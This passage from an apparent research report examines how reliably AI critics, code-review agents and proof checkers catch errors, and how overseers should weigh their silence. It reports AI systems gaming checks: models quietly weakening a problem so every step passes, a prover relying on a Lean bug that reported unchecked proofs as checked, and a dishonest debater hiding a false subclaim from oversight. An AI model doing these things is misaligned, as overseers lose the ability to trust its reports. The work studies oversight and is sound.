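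These percentages aren't directly comparable with recall on bugs, because many of the concerns were matters of judgement, such as whether a rule was needed. But 38 of the concerns were about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project, and none of the agents caught any of these, even though they had the whole project to check against. Codex had the lowest recall, and almost a third of its reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters, so it also produced many of the reports that most resemble a finding of no flaws.

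Sometimes the agents praised the flaw. One instruction file mentioned an old "services" directory that didn't exist, and a human reviewer objected. OpenCode listed the same passage as a strength for getting the folder structure right. CRBugBench has similar cases. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both described what the condition was meant to do. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

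Another of the instruction-file examples is less convincing. Codex and Claude Code both told an author to update a file because Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support. Yang and colleagues say the agents made this up, but Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025. The claim may have been true when the agents reviewed the change, though not yet when the change was made.

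Recall counts both silence and praise on a flawed passage as misses, but an overseer shouldn't treat them as the same evidence. Suppose a critic praises 30% of sound passages and 20% of flawed ones, and says nothing about 65% of sound passages and 30% of flawed ones. These rates are invented, because neither study measured how often agents praise flaws. If a passage has a 30% chance of being flawed before review, silence lowers that chance to about 17%, while praise lowers it only to about 22%.

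Praise would be weaker evidence than silence if it mostly repeated what the author had written, as in the Selenium case, since authors describe faulty and sound code in much the same way. It would be much stronger evidence if the critic gave it only after running the code. Unlike silence, praise usually comes with a reason, so the overseer can check whether the critic tested the code or took the author's word for it.

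### What software testers learned from planted faults

All these benchmarks use natural errors, while most of the recall figures for AI critics come from planted ones. Software testers have long faced the same problem, because they also plant faults to evaluate their tests. They make mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change, such as "greater than" turned into "greater than or equal to", and count how many cause a test to fail. If the tests catch most of the mutants, the testers hope the tests will also catch most real faults.

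A mutant can be useful without resembling a real fault if the two are coupled, meaning that tests that catch the mutant tend to catch the fault too. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites Just and colleagues' finding that 73% of real faults were coupled to mutants. For the other 27%, a perfect score on mutants would give no assurance that the tests catch the fault. The paper also cites two studies in which at least half of real faults involved several places in the code, whereas an ordinary mutant changes only one. It proposes combining two or more changes in one mutant as a compromise between simple planted faults and real ones, which are hard to collect.

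Planted faults can also be too hard to find. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews earlier comparisons. One found that mutants and real faults caused quite similar errors, and another found that faults planted by hand can make a set of tests look worse than it is. AI critics could also look worse than they are when experimenters throw out every planted error that a model finds easily, as Xi and colleagues did.

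*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few faults in algorithms and data structures. The agents in PROBE over-reported wrong arithmetic and comparisons more than any other kind of bug. If so, a critic tested on standard mutants would face an unusually large share of the bugs it is most inclined to report, and its score would probably overstate how well it finds the bugs that maintainers fix.

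Results from one kind of software may not hold for another. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that researchers routinely used mutants as substitutes for real faults in deep-learning programs, but nobody had systematically checked how well mutants represent those faults. The 73% figure is even weaker evidence about errors planted in a psychology paper or a proof than about other kinds of software.

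A test responds only to what the program does when it runs, but a critic reads the code, so it may notice that an altered line clashes with the comment above it or differs in style from the lines around it. These traces of planting, called artefacts, can make a planted error easier for a critic to find than a natural error with the same effect. Evidence that mutants are good substitutes for real bugs when evaluating tests therefore doesn't show that they are when evaluating critics.

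### Planted and unplanted flaws in the same competition

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested the same systems on both planted and real flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe it as the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), experts hand-wrote realistic flaws and put them into real open-source software. The organisers also gave points for finding and repairing flaws that were already in the software.

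*ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that the 2025 final had three unscored practice rounds before the scored one. The organisers took the software from projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs by feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs. *Direction for Detection* (2024) reports that the competition used sanitizers, tools that detect errors such as illegal memory access while a program runs, to confirm that a system had triggered a flaw. Sanitizers give much more reliable labels than a panel of models can, but only for flaws that show up when a program runs.

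The organisers know how many flaws they planted, so they can calculate recall on those. For the unplanted flaws, they know only how many the systems found. A system that finds an unplanted flaw can do more than recognise planted ones, but ten such finds could be most of the unplanted flaws or a tiny fraction of them. Capture-recapture on the teams' finds could estimate the total, but the estimate would probably be too low.

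### The case for planting, and against it

The main advantage of planting errors is that the evaluator knows how many there are. A list of natural errors contains only those that somebody eventually noticed, which are probably easier to find than the rest. Recall measured on natural errors can therefore also overstate a critic's recall on the errors nobody has found, which matter most to an overseer.

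Planting errors also takes less work, as the thousands of model-written errors in the FLAWS study show. Experimenters can plant as many errors of one type as a test needs, and run the critic on the same work with and without an error to measure false alarms. CRBugBench and CR-Bench-v2 can't provide a false-alarm rate this way because every pull request in them contains a bug. New planted errors also can't have appeared in a model's training data, whereas the fixes for old public bugs may have.

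Natural errors don't necessarily have better labels than planted ones, either. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of the bugs in CRBugBench and judged 37 to be valid and detectable from the material available. Paina and colleagues rejected 12 of the 100 they checked. By comparison, Nguyen and colleagues had judged 33 of 40 planted errors valid.

Planted errors can differ from real ones in difficulty and type. Artefacts can make them too easy to find, filtering can make them too hard, and the experimenter may choose a mix of types very unlike the mix in ordinary work. A critic can also be better at finding the kind of error people plant than the kind they make, as CriticGPT's larger advantage on inserted bugs suggests. No study described here has directly tested whether results on planted errors transfer to natural ones, which would require giving current critics both kinds, matched by type, in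 the same works and with the same instructions.

Even the ranking of critics may differ between planted errors and real ones. Four models were tested in both CRBugBench and Litvak's test of errors planted in psychology papers. Of the four, Claude Opus 4.8 found the most bugs in CRBugBench but the fewest planted errors. This may be because papers are so different from code, rather than because the errors were planted, but either way a team choosing a code reviewer shouldn't rely on a model's score in a test on papers.

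### Reweighting recall by type of error

If the mix of error types is the only problem, an overseer can correct for it by measuring recall separately for each type, multiplying each figure by that type's share of the errors in the overseer's own work, and adding the results.

Yang and colleagues tested agents on CRBugBench and on 800 pull requests from two private code collections at a large company. In the public projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, while finding the rest required other files, knowledge of the project or running the code. At the company, only 22.8% were visible in the change. Other things being equal, the odds that an agent found a visible bug were 2.62 times the odds for any other bug. Given that ratio, Opus 5's overall recall of 71.9% implies recall of about 81.9% on visible bugs and 63.3% on the others.

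| | Share in public projects | Share at the company | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug visible in the change | 46.1% | 22.8% | 81.9% |
| Bug not visible in the change | 53.9% | 77.2% | 63.3% |

The predicted recall at the company is 0.228 × 81.9% + 0.772 × 63.3%, or about 67.5%. This figure is approximate because the odds ratio pools all the models and adjusts for factors such as the size of the change. With a 30% base rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance that a bug is present when the critic finds no flaw rises only from about 12% to about 13%.

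The agents actually did much worse than this at the company, with performance dropping by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues calculate that visibility explains a fifth of the gap. They suggest that work at the company also requires specialist knowledge that was missing from the models' training. An overseer who corrected only for the mix of visible and hidden bugs would still have been far too confident in the agents' silence.

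Reweighting fails in this way when recall on a given type of bug differs between the test and the overseer's own work. In PROBE, for the median type, one run of Luna was 6.3 times as likely to find a bug that another Luna run had reported as it was to find a bug that maintainers had fixed. Something other than type made some bugs much easier for the model to find. A critic could therefore score high on planted missing branches, for example, but low on the missing branches that maintainers fix.

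An overseer can check whether a critic misses more natural errors than planted ones by collecting natural errors of each important type from past work and running the critic on both sets in the same way. With 30 natural errors of one type and recall near 60%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop from 90% recall on planted errors to 60% on natural ones, but not a drop to 80%.

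## AI checkers of mathematical proofs

One false step can invalidate a whole mathematical proof, whereas a program with one bug may still do most of its job. If a proof has 100 steps and each has a 99.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole proof has a 61% chance of being right. A checker may have to find one bad step among 99 good ones, and it can't test an ordinary written proof by running it, as it could a program. It also has to tell fatal errors from harmless slips, because long proofs often contain both.

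### Verdicts on university-level proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven model configurations on 888 AI-written proofs. The problems came from university courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. Annotators with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Each model judged whether each proof was valid and explained its verdict. A verdict of "valid" is the null critique here.

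| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Chance that an accepted proof is invalid, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.34 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.38 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.54 | 19% |
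| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.64 | 22% |

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a model accepts invalid proofs divided by the rate at which it accepts valid ones. It is 0.34 (26.7/78.9) for GPT-5.5 and 0.54 (51.0/94.0) for Gemini. Acceptance by Gemini is weaker evidence that a proof is valid, because Gemini accepts about half of the invalid proofs. Someone who submits only valid proofs will still find Gemini more reliable, since it rejects fewer of them.

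A 30% base rate of invalid proofs is low for AI-written proofs of hard problems. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs for another part of the benchmark, 35.5% of its undergraduate-level proofs and 51.1% of its doctoral-level ones failed. If 51% of proofs are invalid, a proof that GPT-5.5 accepts still has a 26% chance of being invalid, and one that Gemini accepts has a 36% chance. But Kong and colleagues dropped proofs that were easy for a smaller model to judge, so these checkers probably do better on a more typical mix.

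GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave the right reason for only 55.1% of all invalid proofs. For the other 18%, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. This doesn't affect an overseer who follows the verdicts, but one who checks the stated reason may find it groundless and accept an invalid proof. An overseer who dismisses every wrong or incomplete objection accepts all of the valid proofs, including the 21% that GPT-5.5 wrongly rejects, and 44.9% of the invalid ones. The chance that an accepted proof is invalid then rises from 13% to 16%.

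Almost all of those wrong rejections came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as an error. Among the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% had reasoning errors, such as circular arguments and unjustified leaps, and 22% had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. Structural errors accounted for only two of the 94 failures among GPT-5.5's own proofs, so a model can avoid a kind of error when writing proofs and still miss it when checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 came second to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate-level proofs, yet it accepted most of the invalid proofs it checked.

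Kong and colleagues also trained their own checker on proofs that experts had annotated. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 proofs that the checker hadn't trained on, a single run rejected 77.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of the valid ones. Eight runs together rejected 85.0% and accepted 79.4%. If 30% of proofs are invalid, the chance that an accepted proof is invalid is 11% after one run and 7% after eight.

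If the eight runs had been independent, together they would have accepted fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000, but only 19% of valid ones. The runs evidently agree most of the time, so the seven extra runs reject few additional proofs, valid or invalid.

Newer models are better at this task, at least within one family. The likelihood ratio in the same test fell from 0.52 for GPT-5.2 to 0.34 for the later GPT-5.5. Models released since the test probably do better still.

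### Errors that authors later corrected

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested checkers on natural errors in research mathematics. They looked for papers posted to the online archive arXiv between 2023 and 2025 whose authors later added a note that a particular lemma, theorem or proposition was wrong. After checking these by hand, they had 100 papers with 109 known errors. In one note, the author says that the proof of Lemma 5 is incorrect and that nobody knows whether the main result is true. In another, a colleague had found a mistake in a calculation, but the main results still held.

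A checker received the uncorrected paper and listed the places where it found errors. Naming the right lemma counted as a hit, even if the checker's explanation of the error was wrong.

Long proofs are hard to check partly because a step may depend on conditions from many pages earlier. The pseudo-formal method tries to remove this difficulty by having a model first rewrite the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the conclusions of any other modules its argument relies on. A further step discards trivial objections and traces the rest back to the original text. Barkallah and colleagues repeated the process up to eight times and pooled the errors it found.

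In one competition proof, an early module showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later module treated this as showing that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The checker read both statements together and flagged the unsupported step.

If the model repairs an error while rewriting a proof and doesn't report it, the checker may find no flaw even though the author's proof has one. Barkallah and colleagues told the model not to repair anything and had it compare each module with the original. On competition proofs, removing the comparison made the results only slightly worse.

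With a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, both the pseudo-formal method and an ordinary prompt found around 90% of the false steps in competition proofs after eight runs. On the research papers, both missed roughly 40% of the known errors, though the pseudo-formal method found more than the ordinary prompt. Recall on competition proofs is therefore a poor guide to recall on research. If a lemma has a 30% chance of containing an error and the checker never raises false alarms, a report of no errors lowers that chance to 4% when the checker's recall is 90%, but only to 15% when its recall is 60%.

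Both methods also listed several errors per paper that matched no correction. Some of these may be real, because authors don't notice every error or mention every correction in their notes. The measured precision is therefore a lower bound. The same was true in PROBE, where coding agents found many bugs that maintainers hadn't yet fixed.

To measure precision properly, Barkallah and colleagues used 16 proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and experts referee the AI systems' answers. The referees agreed on all 16 proofs, 13 of which were flawed, with 24 errors in total. This time, a critic was credited with finding an error only if it explained the error correctly. One run of the pseudo-formal method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, and 77% of the errors it reported were real. With an ordinary prompt, the figures were 54%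 and 76%.

The difference in recall is about three errors, so a second set of proofs could easily reverse it. Further runs raised the pseudo-formal method's recall to 71% but hardly helped the ordinary prompt. The test included only three correct proofs, too few for a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate.

### Requiring support for every step

Most checkers accept a proof unless they find something wrong with it. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an agent with the opposite default. The agent splits a proof into steps and tries to write out the full argument for each one. It lists what each step takes from the proof itself, from outside literature and from routine logic. It marks a step as verified only if the expanded argument holds and every outside result has a proof or a precise citation.

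The agent accepts a proof only when it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms an error or makes no progress in five attempts in a row. An ordinary critic, by contrast, can skip a step and still report no flaw.

Sun used 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid, to compare the agent with three ordinary checkers based on GPT-5.4. One checker received the whole proof with a standard prompt, another was told to be strict, and the third read the proof sentence by sentence. Over three trials, they accepted an average of 2.3, 2 and 1 of the 10 invalid proofs, respectively. All three repeatedly accepted the same invalid proof, written by an AI agent called Aletheia. Sun thinks the proof's formal style disguised false claims about mathematics that the model didn't know well. The checkers' acceptance of that proof on repeated runs added no new evidence that it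 was valid.

The step-level agent rejected all ten invalid proofs but also failed to accept three of the valid ones. Two of those proofs needed certain numbers to be nonzero. Experts in the field take this for granted, but the definition in the problem doesn't guarantee it.

Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that the agent is better. A checker that rejects all ten could still accept up to 26% of such proofs. At that rate, the likelihood ratio of its acceptance would be 0.36, about the same as GPT-5.5's in the larger test by Kong and colleagues. The agent and the sentence-by-sentence checker also each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly.

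Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to find flaws or gaps rather than say whether each proof was correct. Sun suspects Gemini had trained on public discussions of these problems. The wording of the prompt may also have helped, as it did when Liu and Shah asked GPT-4 to look for errors rather than review a paper.

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, report a better record for a system that writes and checks proofs of open research problems. Its checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields confirmed all 17. This result directly measures how often an accepted proof is sound, which is what an overseer wants to know. Taken alone, 17 out of 17 is consistent with up to 16% of accepted proofs being invalid.

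If nearly all of the 197 rejected proofs were invalid, the checker accepted none of almost 200 invalid proofs, which would put its miss rate at no more than about 1.5%. But many of these proofs were attempts at unsolved problems, so they may have been easy to reject, and attempts at the same problem may have shared the same mistake.

An and colleagues also found that models sometimes changed the problem, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. Every step of such a proof can be valid, so a checker that examines only the steps could correctly report no false step and leave the overseer wrongly believing that the original problem was solved. QED therefore compares the statement in the proof with the original problem word by word.

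### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results it has already checked. AI critics often miss omitted steps, but Lean won't accept a proof until somebody fills them in.

Acceptance by Lean is positive evidence that a proof is complete, while a critic's silence means only that its search found no flaw. If Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, the likelihood ratio of its acceptance (invalid to valid) is close to zero, and the base rate of invalid proofs hardly matters. The lack of a Lean proof is little reason to doubt an argument, because most valid proofs have never been translated into Lean.

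An overseer still has to confirm that the code passes Lean's check and see what it assumes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof that the company's model Claude wrote in about eleven days. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof, puts the code at 13 million lines. The mathematician's own computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a 96-core machine lent by Anthropic.

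Lean has also had bugs. The Xena post mentions one in the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes another in the surrounding software, which let a command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three solutions by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug before Lean's developers fixed it. Such bugs are a reason to recheck important proofs with a current version, but a more common problem is that Lean correctly checks a proof of the wrong statement.

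### When the formal statement says something else

The Xena post gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass Lean's check.

A false statement like this wastes effort but can't mislead anyone who waits for a proof. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is a greater risk to an overseer. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite Erdős Problem 124, whose formal version was weaker than the mathematician Paul Erdős intended. Nobody noticed until an AI system found a trivial proof of it.

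Other faults come from Lean's conventions and from contradictory assumptions. Lean evaluates 2/0 as 0, and with natural numbers it also evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula can look right but mean something else. In one benchmark problem, the assumptions contradicted each other. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the conclusion without doing the mathematics.

To find out how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault. Half of the 398 were the same kind of fault in one benchmark, whose files assumed something without proof. Many of the versions are also copies of one another, so neither total gives an error rate.

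FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 demonstrated faults in 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its problems had a demonstrated fault. The true share of faulty problems is probably higher, because the automatic checks can't detect whether a statement means what its author intended.

The faults can raise or lower a model's score. Two provers solved none of 20 problems that were impossible as stated. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Some statements in ProofNet had been too weak, and the provers the group tested scored lower on a corrected version.

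In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but an overseer who assumed it did would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of the papers with code.

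An AI critic can help compare a formal statement with its informal original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 such pairs for 92 problems and asked it to check each pair for six types of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real, and its overall accuracy was 54.6%. These figures imply that it raised a false alarm in about 52% of the cases with no error.

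The likelihood ratio of GPT-5.2's silence is then 0.09/0.48, or 0.19, which would lower a 30% chance of a given type of error to about 7%. That is stronger evidence than acceptance by any of the general-purpose models that Kong and colleagues tested on proofs. The tasks are very different, and comparing two short statements may be easier than checking a long argument. But GPT-5.2 was silent in fewer than half of the sound cases, so a person would have to look at the rest.

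### Errors that experts had left in print

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into Lean. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

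Most of the errors this exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions in theorems. Axiom also lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. Even if each came from a different article, about 93% of the articles had none, so experts were usually justified in accepting any one article. But the classification depends on all of the articles, so one serious gap was enough to leave the published proof incomplete.

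The largest problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification relies. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces it to a proof Walter published in 1986, in which a claim fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom and the group theorists Lyons and Solomon proved a new result that fills the gap. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their formal proof avoids the faulty argument by a different route. Cook writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

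For 40 years, then, experts relied on a true theorem and mistakenly accepted its proof. Their lack of objections was probably better evidence for the theorem than for its proof, because many people had used the classification and might have come across a missing group. But using a theorem gives nobody a reason to reread its proof, so their silence was weak evidence that Walter's steps were valid. These users didn't meet Goldberg's condition that a source must cover the subject before its silence counts.

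Lean's acceptance shows that the classification of finite simple groups is true as the code states it, but the accuracy of that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups in the classification that belong to no infinite family. Testa (2026) warns in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that AI-written definitions tend to misstate the intended mathematics more often than human-written ones.

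Xena considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition accidentally left out a real simple group, the list would be incomplete, the theorem would be false, and Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. That reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If the definition of one listed group also covered groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

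## Accepting an answer because no rival model could fault it

Most AI answers come without a formal proof, and many are too long or too hard for a person to check in full. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for such answers called critique-resilient correctness. Under this standard, an answer counts as correct if no critic produces a checkable demonstration of an error in it within a fixed budget of effort, so an answer that no critic objects to is correct by definition.

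### Witnesses of error

Checking one alleged error is much easier than checking a whole answer. There may be nobody who can confirm that a 50-page proof is valid, but a person can often tell whether a particular step follows from the one before. Marro and colleagues call anything that demonstrates an error a witness, such as a counterexample to a lemma, a test that a program fails, or a contradiction between two passages. A verifier, either a person or a model, looks at the witness and the relevant excerpt, then upholds the claim of an error, rejects it or leaves it unresolved.

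A critic can make three kinds of claim. In an incorrectness claim, it identifies a specific error. In an obscurity claim, it objects that nobody could check the answer within the budget because an important step is missing or unexplained. If the verifier upholds either claim, the answer fails. Without obscurity claims, a model could win by writing something that no critic could follow. In an ill-posedness claim, the critic objects to the question itself, for example because it has two reasonable readings with different answers. If the verifier upholds that claim, the question is dropped and nobody scores.

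Marro and colleagues concede that an answer can survive criticism and still be wrong, because the critics may have failed to produce a witness against it. An upheld witness does show that the answer is wrong, since they require verifiers never to uphold an invalid one. They still call surviving criticism the strongest guarantee available once people can no longer write hard enough questions, confirm a reference answer or judge a whole solution, because people can then check only narrow claims. Formal proof would give a stronger guarantee, but they argue that it covers too few tasks and needs too much human guidance. The Lean proofs that AI agents wrote in 2026 weaken the objection about human guidance, at least for mathematics.

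The guarantee also depends on verifiers recognising valid witnesses, which the definition doesn't require. If a critic finds a real error but the verifier wrongly rejects the witness, the answer survives. It also survives if the critic is right that there is an error but misidentifies it, because judges must reject such a claim under the rules.

### Eight models examine one another

To try the method, Marro and colleagues had eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. Each model also had to answer its own questions, and a question entered the test only if that answer survived criticism from all seven other models.

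Those seven then answered the question themselves. The model that wrote the question either accepted each answer, which settled the matter, or criticised it. After a criticism, the two models could argue for up to five turns each, and then the other six voted. A unanimous vote was final. Otherwise, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided, using any tool they wanted, including AI models.

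| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The critic accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| The critic objected and lost | 25 |
| The critic objected and won | 593 |
| The model gave no answer | 78 |
| Total | 1,897 |

Of the 1,226 answers counted as correct, 98% were accepted because the model that wrote the question raised no objection, so neither the panel nor a person had to review them. The definition refers to a set of critics, but here the set had only one member, which was sometimes perhaps too weak for its acceptance to be a severe test in Mayo's sense. For instance, only GPT-4o could challenge GPT-5.2's answers to the 37 questions GPT-4o wrote.

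The method ranked models well. Its ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with rankings from three mathematics contests, and scores fitted to some of the questions predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest. The ranking also hardly changed when models as weak as GPT-3.5 replaced the human adjudicators. But people had decided only 44 of the disputes over answers, so the ranking could hardly have changed if the models replaced them only in those disputes. A ranking can also be accurate when many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as the critics are about equally lenient to every model.

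To look for missed errors, Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, check whether surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, since at least one answer in a contradictory pair must be wrong. It found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. GPT-3.5's surviving answers contradicted GPT-5.2's in 9 of 62 cases. If GPT-5.2 was right each time, at least about 15% of those GPT-3.5 answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 judged about 84% of all GPT-3.5's answers to be wrong, so the critics' acceptance was strong evidence that an answer was right, though far from conclusive. The true share of wrong survivors may be higher than 15%, because many questions asked for a proof, and a flawed proof of a true statement doesn't contradict a correct proof of it.

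Among the four strongest models, at most 0.4% of pairs contradicted each other. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that better critics miss fewer errors, but GPT-5.4 judged 97% to 99% of these models' answers to be right, so there were few errors to miss. This comparison also cannot detect correlated misses, because two models that make the same mistake agree.

GPT-5.4 also agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, and the paper concludes from this that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. The F1 scores published with these figures are almost exactly what they would be if the sample contained no acceptances, only objections. If it did, the figures measure precision and are little help in estimating how many errors the critics missed.

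When an answer survives, the scoring system records the same outcome whether the question was easy or the critic missed an error. Marro and colleagues, like an overseer, couldn't tell these cases apart, so they gave each model a single score for both asking hard questions and spotting errors.

### When both sides know there is a flaw

Critique-resilient correctness works only if someone can point to the error in a wrong answer. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a case where nobody can, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises in recursive debate, where one player, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and her opponent, Bob, chooses one to challenge. Alice then splits that subclaim, and they continue until the claim is small enough for a person to judge. A dishonest Alice can choose a split in which one subclaim is false but neither player can tell which. Barnes's experiments produced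 such arguments without anyone setting out to create them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. The number 91 works as a small example. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal a factor. Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime anyway. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out the numbers from 2 to 9. She makes four subclaims: 91 has no factor among 2 and 3, none among 4 and 5, none among 6 and 7, and none among 8 and 9. Bob knows that at least one is false, and he wins by trying a few divisions and finding that 7 is a factor.

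If 91 is replaced with a 600-digit number made by multiplying two large random primes, a similar test still shows quickly that the number isn't prime. But nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob can only guess which claim is false. If he guesses right, Alice splits that range into ten more. The chance that he guesses right three rounds in a row is 1 in 1,000. His failure to expose a false claim is therefore almost no evidence that the number is prime, and both players know that it isn't.

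In this example, the protocol of Marro and colleagues might still work, because Bob could submit the test as a witness and a verifier could repeat the calculation. The problem is harder when a verifier couldn't check Bob's reason for doubt. OpenAI's summary critics, for example, sometimes gave a high probability of a flaw they didn't describe. A critic in that position has to stay silent or make a claim it can't support.

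### Betting on the flaw instead of finding it

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first released in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim. Alice still splits the claim, but Bob only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to the size of his error if she is right about the direction, and loses by the same amount if she is wrong.

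The debate continues with the subclaim she picked. In the last round, a human decides whether the claim is true. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply, so he can't be inconsistent between rounds without giving Alice a chance to gain reward. The rewards grow with each round, so that an honest Alice who eventually exposes an error by Bob recovers her earlier losses.

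In the example of the ten ranges, suppose for simplicity that a judge could settle any one of them at once. Bob says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his certainty that the number is not prime. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" does no better. She can expect to gain only if she knows where the factor is.

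Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can prevent her from gaining from her dishonesty. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each step has to split a claim into only a few subclaims. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find him some other way.

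The protection against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. For an honest Alice to win, the theorem also assumes that she can split the claim into parts and answer every part correctly, and that the people who judge the smallest claims get them right. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors about its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

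*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains stability with a claim that is true if most of the papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, and ρ is about 4. If she says only 50 do, one mistake is enough to make the claim false, and ρ is 50. A proof whose 100 steps must all be valid has a ρ of 100.

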